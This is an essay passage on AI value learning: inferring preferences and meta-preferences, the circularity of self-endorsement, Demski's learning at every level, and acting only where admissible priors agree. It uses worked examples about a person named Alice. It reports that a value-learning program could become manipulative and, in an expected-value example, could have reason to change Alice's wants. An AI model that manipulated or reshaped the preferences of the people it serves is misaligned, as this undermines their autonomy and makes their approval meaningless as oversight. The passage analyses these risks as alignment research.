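Steiner's example is a smoker. A model in which the smoker wants cigarettes predicts the smoker's behaviour well, but the smoker would rather have others treat the craving as an addiction than as a true preference. In the fourth step, the system would begin to favour models that treat it as an addiction. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner says that preferences are patterns we use to predict and describe people, and are not written down inside anyone's head. The smoker can therefore be described in several ways, and the smoker's own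 view is one reason to choose one description over another.

This approach can exclude some strange interpretations. *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that a system that always treats people as rational may have to invent ridiculous influences on their choices, such as the position of Venus affecting how much someone enjoys a cigarette. Most people would reject that account of themselves. They might also endorse general rules, for example that an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice between the others. In one story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Someone who accepts the rule would call the switch a mistake.

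But the system learns what people endorse from what they say and do, and a degenerate pair can explain that evidence too. Its designers have to decide which remarks count as sincere before the first round can begin. Steiner leaves open a similar question about which judgments about biases and true preferences to build in at the start.

### Priors that endorse themselves

*Reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, has the same circular form. Someone adjusts their general principles and particular judgments to each other until they no longer want to change either. The result has a kind of support because every part fits the others, but more than one result can have that support.

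Let $c$ be the weight an observer gives to a charitable reading of Alice, on which her choices mostly reflect what she wants. On some days she says "trust my choices", and on others "I can talk myself into anything". An observer who starts with a weight of at least 0.5 takes the confident remarks as her considered view and the doubts as passing moods, and concludes that she would endorse a weight of 0.9. An observer who starts lower takes the doubts as insight and the confidence as self-deception, and concludes that she would endorse 0.1. If $f(c)$ is the weight she seems to endorse, then

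$$f(c)=\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if } c\ge 0.5\\ 0.1 & \text{if } c<0.5\end{cases}$$

Alice, as understood by an observer with weight $c$, approves of that weight when $f(c)=c$, which holds here for both 0.9 and 0.1. An observer who starts at 0.55 ends at 0.9, and one who starts at 0.45 ends at 0.1. Each can truthfully say that Alice, as they understand her, approves of the weight they reached.

The table compares this case with two others.

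| Weight that Alice seems to endorse | Result from 0.45 | Result from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if $c$ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 if $c$ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | alternates forever | alternates forever |
| $0.6+0.2c$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the middle row, Alice consistently says not to trust her. A charitable observer believes her and so stops trusting her, while an uncharitable one discounts the warning and starts trusting her again. In the last row, the way the observer reads Alice affects her apparent endorsement only slightly. Each round then reduces the gap between two observers to a fifth of its previous size, so they end up agreeing. The circle can therefore make the starting prior irrelevant, but only if people's apparent views about themselves depend weakly enough on how the observer interprets them. The rule for reading those views still matters, because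 if another rule gave $0.4+0.2c$ for the same remarks, everyone would agree on 0.5 instead.

Asking Alice may not settle her view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Suppose a program uses Alice's answer as its starting weight. She might say 0.45 if it first asks about her regrets and 0.55 if it first asks about her successes. In the first row of the table, that small difference would decide whether the program ended at 0.1 or 0.9.

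A program that spends years with Alice could also change what she endorses. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, and that AI systems increasingly shape what people value and endorse. Her approval might then show only how successfully the program had influenced her. Steiner warns that a system which assumes people can't be manipulated would become very manipulative, because it would take their approval of its deceptions as proof that they enjoy being deceived.

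Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program may have a reason to change people's wants even if it assigns a low probability to the new wants being genuine. Suppose that leaving Alice alone is worth 10 by her present wants. The program could instead give her a want that is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 100 if the new want counts as hers and 9.5 if it does not. If the program assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the new want counting as hers, the expected value of changing her is $0.01\times100+0.99\times9.5$, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the program should change her.

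### Where a circular process stops

Armstrong objects that, in reflective equilibrium, "the morality judges itself". In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he notes that the process stops when a person no longer wants to change anything, regardless of the values they started with. Errors are also more likely to end the process too early than to prolong it. Someone trying to reconcile respect for traditional cultures with individual freedom could simplify the task by dropping one of them, and would then have no reason to bring it back. If each revision has a 1 per cent chance of losing a value by mistake, the chance of losing it within 100 revisions is about 63 per cent.

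Even a process without errors can end in a bad outcome. Armstrong illustrates this with a game in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*. In a simple version, two players each name a whole number of euros from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 euros extra. They start at 100 each and take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to. One moves to 99 and would get 101 euros, so the other moves to 98, which would pay 100 instead of 99. They stop at 0 and 1, where one player gets 2 euros and the other gets nothing. Every change benefited the player who made it, but both would have been far better off staying at 100.

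Armstrong's main remedy is to penalise a process for moving too far from people's initial values. In the example with two self-endorsing weights, suppose an observer always averages the weight Alice seems to endorse with the starting weight. An observer who starts at 0.55 then ends at 0.725, and one who starts at 0.45 ends at 0.275. These results are closer together than 0.9 and 0.1, but they depend on the starting weight, on how distance is measured and on the size of the penalty. The penalty seems a sensible precaution, but using it means giving up the idea that self-endorsement alone can justify the result.

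Steiner accepts the circularity and argues in *Goodhart* (2021) that people have no single set of true values for a system to find. Several accounts of the same person can be acceptable, and people may simply prefer that an AI interpret them a certain way, with "no deep justification needed". This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the answer isn't unique. But if 0.9 means leaving Alice alone and 0.1 means overruling her, someone still has to decide whether both are acceptable, and they can't settle that by showing that each is acceptable by its own standard.

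### Learning at every level

The remaining option is to let the regress continue and try to learn from it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues for this in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). Nobody can write down a perfect *loss function*, the numerical measure of error that a learning program is built to reduce, so the usual response is to make the program uncertain about what people value and let it learn. Demski replies that this may leave "the same problem one level up", because we don't know how to specify perfectly how the program should learn either. He therefore wants a system that can accept corrections at every level and treats no level as certain.

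For Alice, the lowest level would be what she wants. The next would be how far to trust her when she says she regrets something, and the one above that would be how to decide which kinds of evidence to trust. People can't give useful feedback about the fortieth level. If the system learned about each level separately, it would remain uncertain about the high ones, and Demski thinks this would make learning at the lower ones almost impossible. He proposes sharing feedback between levels. For example, if people correct the system for believing what Alice says in front of her boss, it might learn that people often say what others want to hear. It could then apply this lesson to people's advice about how to interpret her and about which advice to trust.

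Demski also wants people to be able to correct the system's reasoning, even when they can't point to a wrong conclusion. To allow this, he wants hypotheses to judge one another and themselves. Adding a separate part to supervise the rest would be easier, but nothing would supervise that part, so the regress would simply stop there. His approach is technically awkward because confidence in a hypothesis could depend on confidence in that same hypothesis. An observation would change each hypothesis's probability directly, and then again as the hypotheses that approve or disapprove of it gained or lost weight. Demski suspects that this would violate Bayes' rule, and says it is unclear how the updating should work.

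Designers have to make several assumptions before a system can use feedback on some levels to predict feedback on others. Suppose people have reviewed ten of the system's rules on each of the three lowest levels and approved 24 of the 30. If the system treats all levels as alike, it will predict that people will approve about 80 per cent of its rules on the fourth level. If it treats the levels as unrelated, this feedback gives it no basis for a prediction. The feedback can't show which assumption is right. A preference for simple patterns might favour treating the levels as alike, as it would in science, but it can't show that people's approval is the right standard. The designers still have to specify whose reactions count as feedback, what those reactions are about and how they change the system's probabilities.

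A reviewer who signs as Jérémy raised similar concerns in a 2021 review of Demski's agenda, written as part of a project with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman. Demski had suggested that some principles, such as Occam's razor, might apply at all levels, and Jérémy asked what would provide feedback on how the system applies Occam's razor. He thought a system that accepts feedback about itself could stop the regress, but that such a system would be "highly dependent on its initial prior". Nothing guarantees that two such systems would reach the same conclusions. Demski's own design attempt looks for a *fixed point*, a state that the learning process no longer changes. This ends the regress by making it circular, and there can be more than one stable result.

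Jérémy also criticises Demski's main example, language learning. People hear plenty of mistakes and can't state all the rules, but they still learn to speak correctly. Jérémy replies that there is no single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different standards. The same could be true of interpreting people. A doctor and a close friend might use different norms to decide what counts as a mistake, and learning at more levels wouldn't show which norms a program should adopt.

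Jérémy notes that combining all the levels works only if higher levels don't keep adding more important information. Suppose the first level of review changes the weight on the charitable reading by 0.1, and each further level changes it by half as much as the one before. All the later changes then total at most 0.1, and those after the fifth level total at most about 0.006, so the system could safely stop after five levels. If every level could change the weight by another 0.1, the system couldn't safely stop at any level.

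Demski writes that "We can't avoid all assumptions", and mainly wants to prevent designers from committing to more than they intend. They may mean that good things lie roughly in some direction, but a loss function treats its target as exact. His approach seems to have an advantage, because a system that can revise its rules can recover from some of its designers' mistakes, though only those that its initial rules allow it to recognise.

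### Acting only on what the priors agree on

A program could avoid choosing a single prior by acting only when the same action is best under every admissible prior. This applies the robust Bayesian approach to actions. It still requires a judgment about which priors to include.

If the program includes every prior, the only comparison of actions that holds under all of them is that actions with exactly the same consequences are equally good. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, by Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and a prior can put nearly all its probability on that pair. For any two actions with different consequences, one reward function favours the first and its negative favours the second. Doing nothing is also unsafe under some priors, as the regret bound showed.

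Suppose instead that the program considers just three interpretations of Alice and her paper. The table shows how much each action would help or harm her compared with doing nothing.

| Action | She wants to finish but puts it off | She likes working at the last minute | She wants the paper unfinished and acts against that wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up her draft | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Send a reminder | +2 | −0.2 | −2 |
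| Block her television until she writes | +3 | −3 | −3 |

If the program allows every prior over the three interpretations, no action has unanimous support. If it excludes the third interpretation, all the remaining priors support the backup. If it excludes the second as well, the remaining priors support all three actions. Her behaviour is the same in every case, so how much the program may do depends only on which priors it allows. That choice of priors is therefore the normative assumption, and someone can ask for a reason for it just as they could for a single prior.

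The approach is still useful because it shows how strong an assumption each action needs. The backup has a positive expected value as long as the third interpretation's probability is below one half, so the program doesn't have to exclude that interpretation first. If it is excluded, the reminder is worth sending when the probability that Alice is putting the paper off is above about 9 per cent, and blocking the television is worthwhile when that probability is above 50 per cent. People who disagree about procrastination could therefore agree on the backup, and perhaps on the reminder.

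Steiner recommends similar caution. He expects models of a person to agree fairly well in familiar circumstances and to conflict in very strange ones, where the idea that the person has preferences may itself no longer apply, so he would want an AI to avoid creating such circumstances. A reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. The system also consults only models that pass Steiner's starting rules, so those rules limit what counts as disagreement.

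When no action has unanimous support, the program needs a default. Doing nothing, which seems the natural choice, would let Alice's deadline pass, and on the first interpretation that is the outcome she most wants to avoid.
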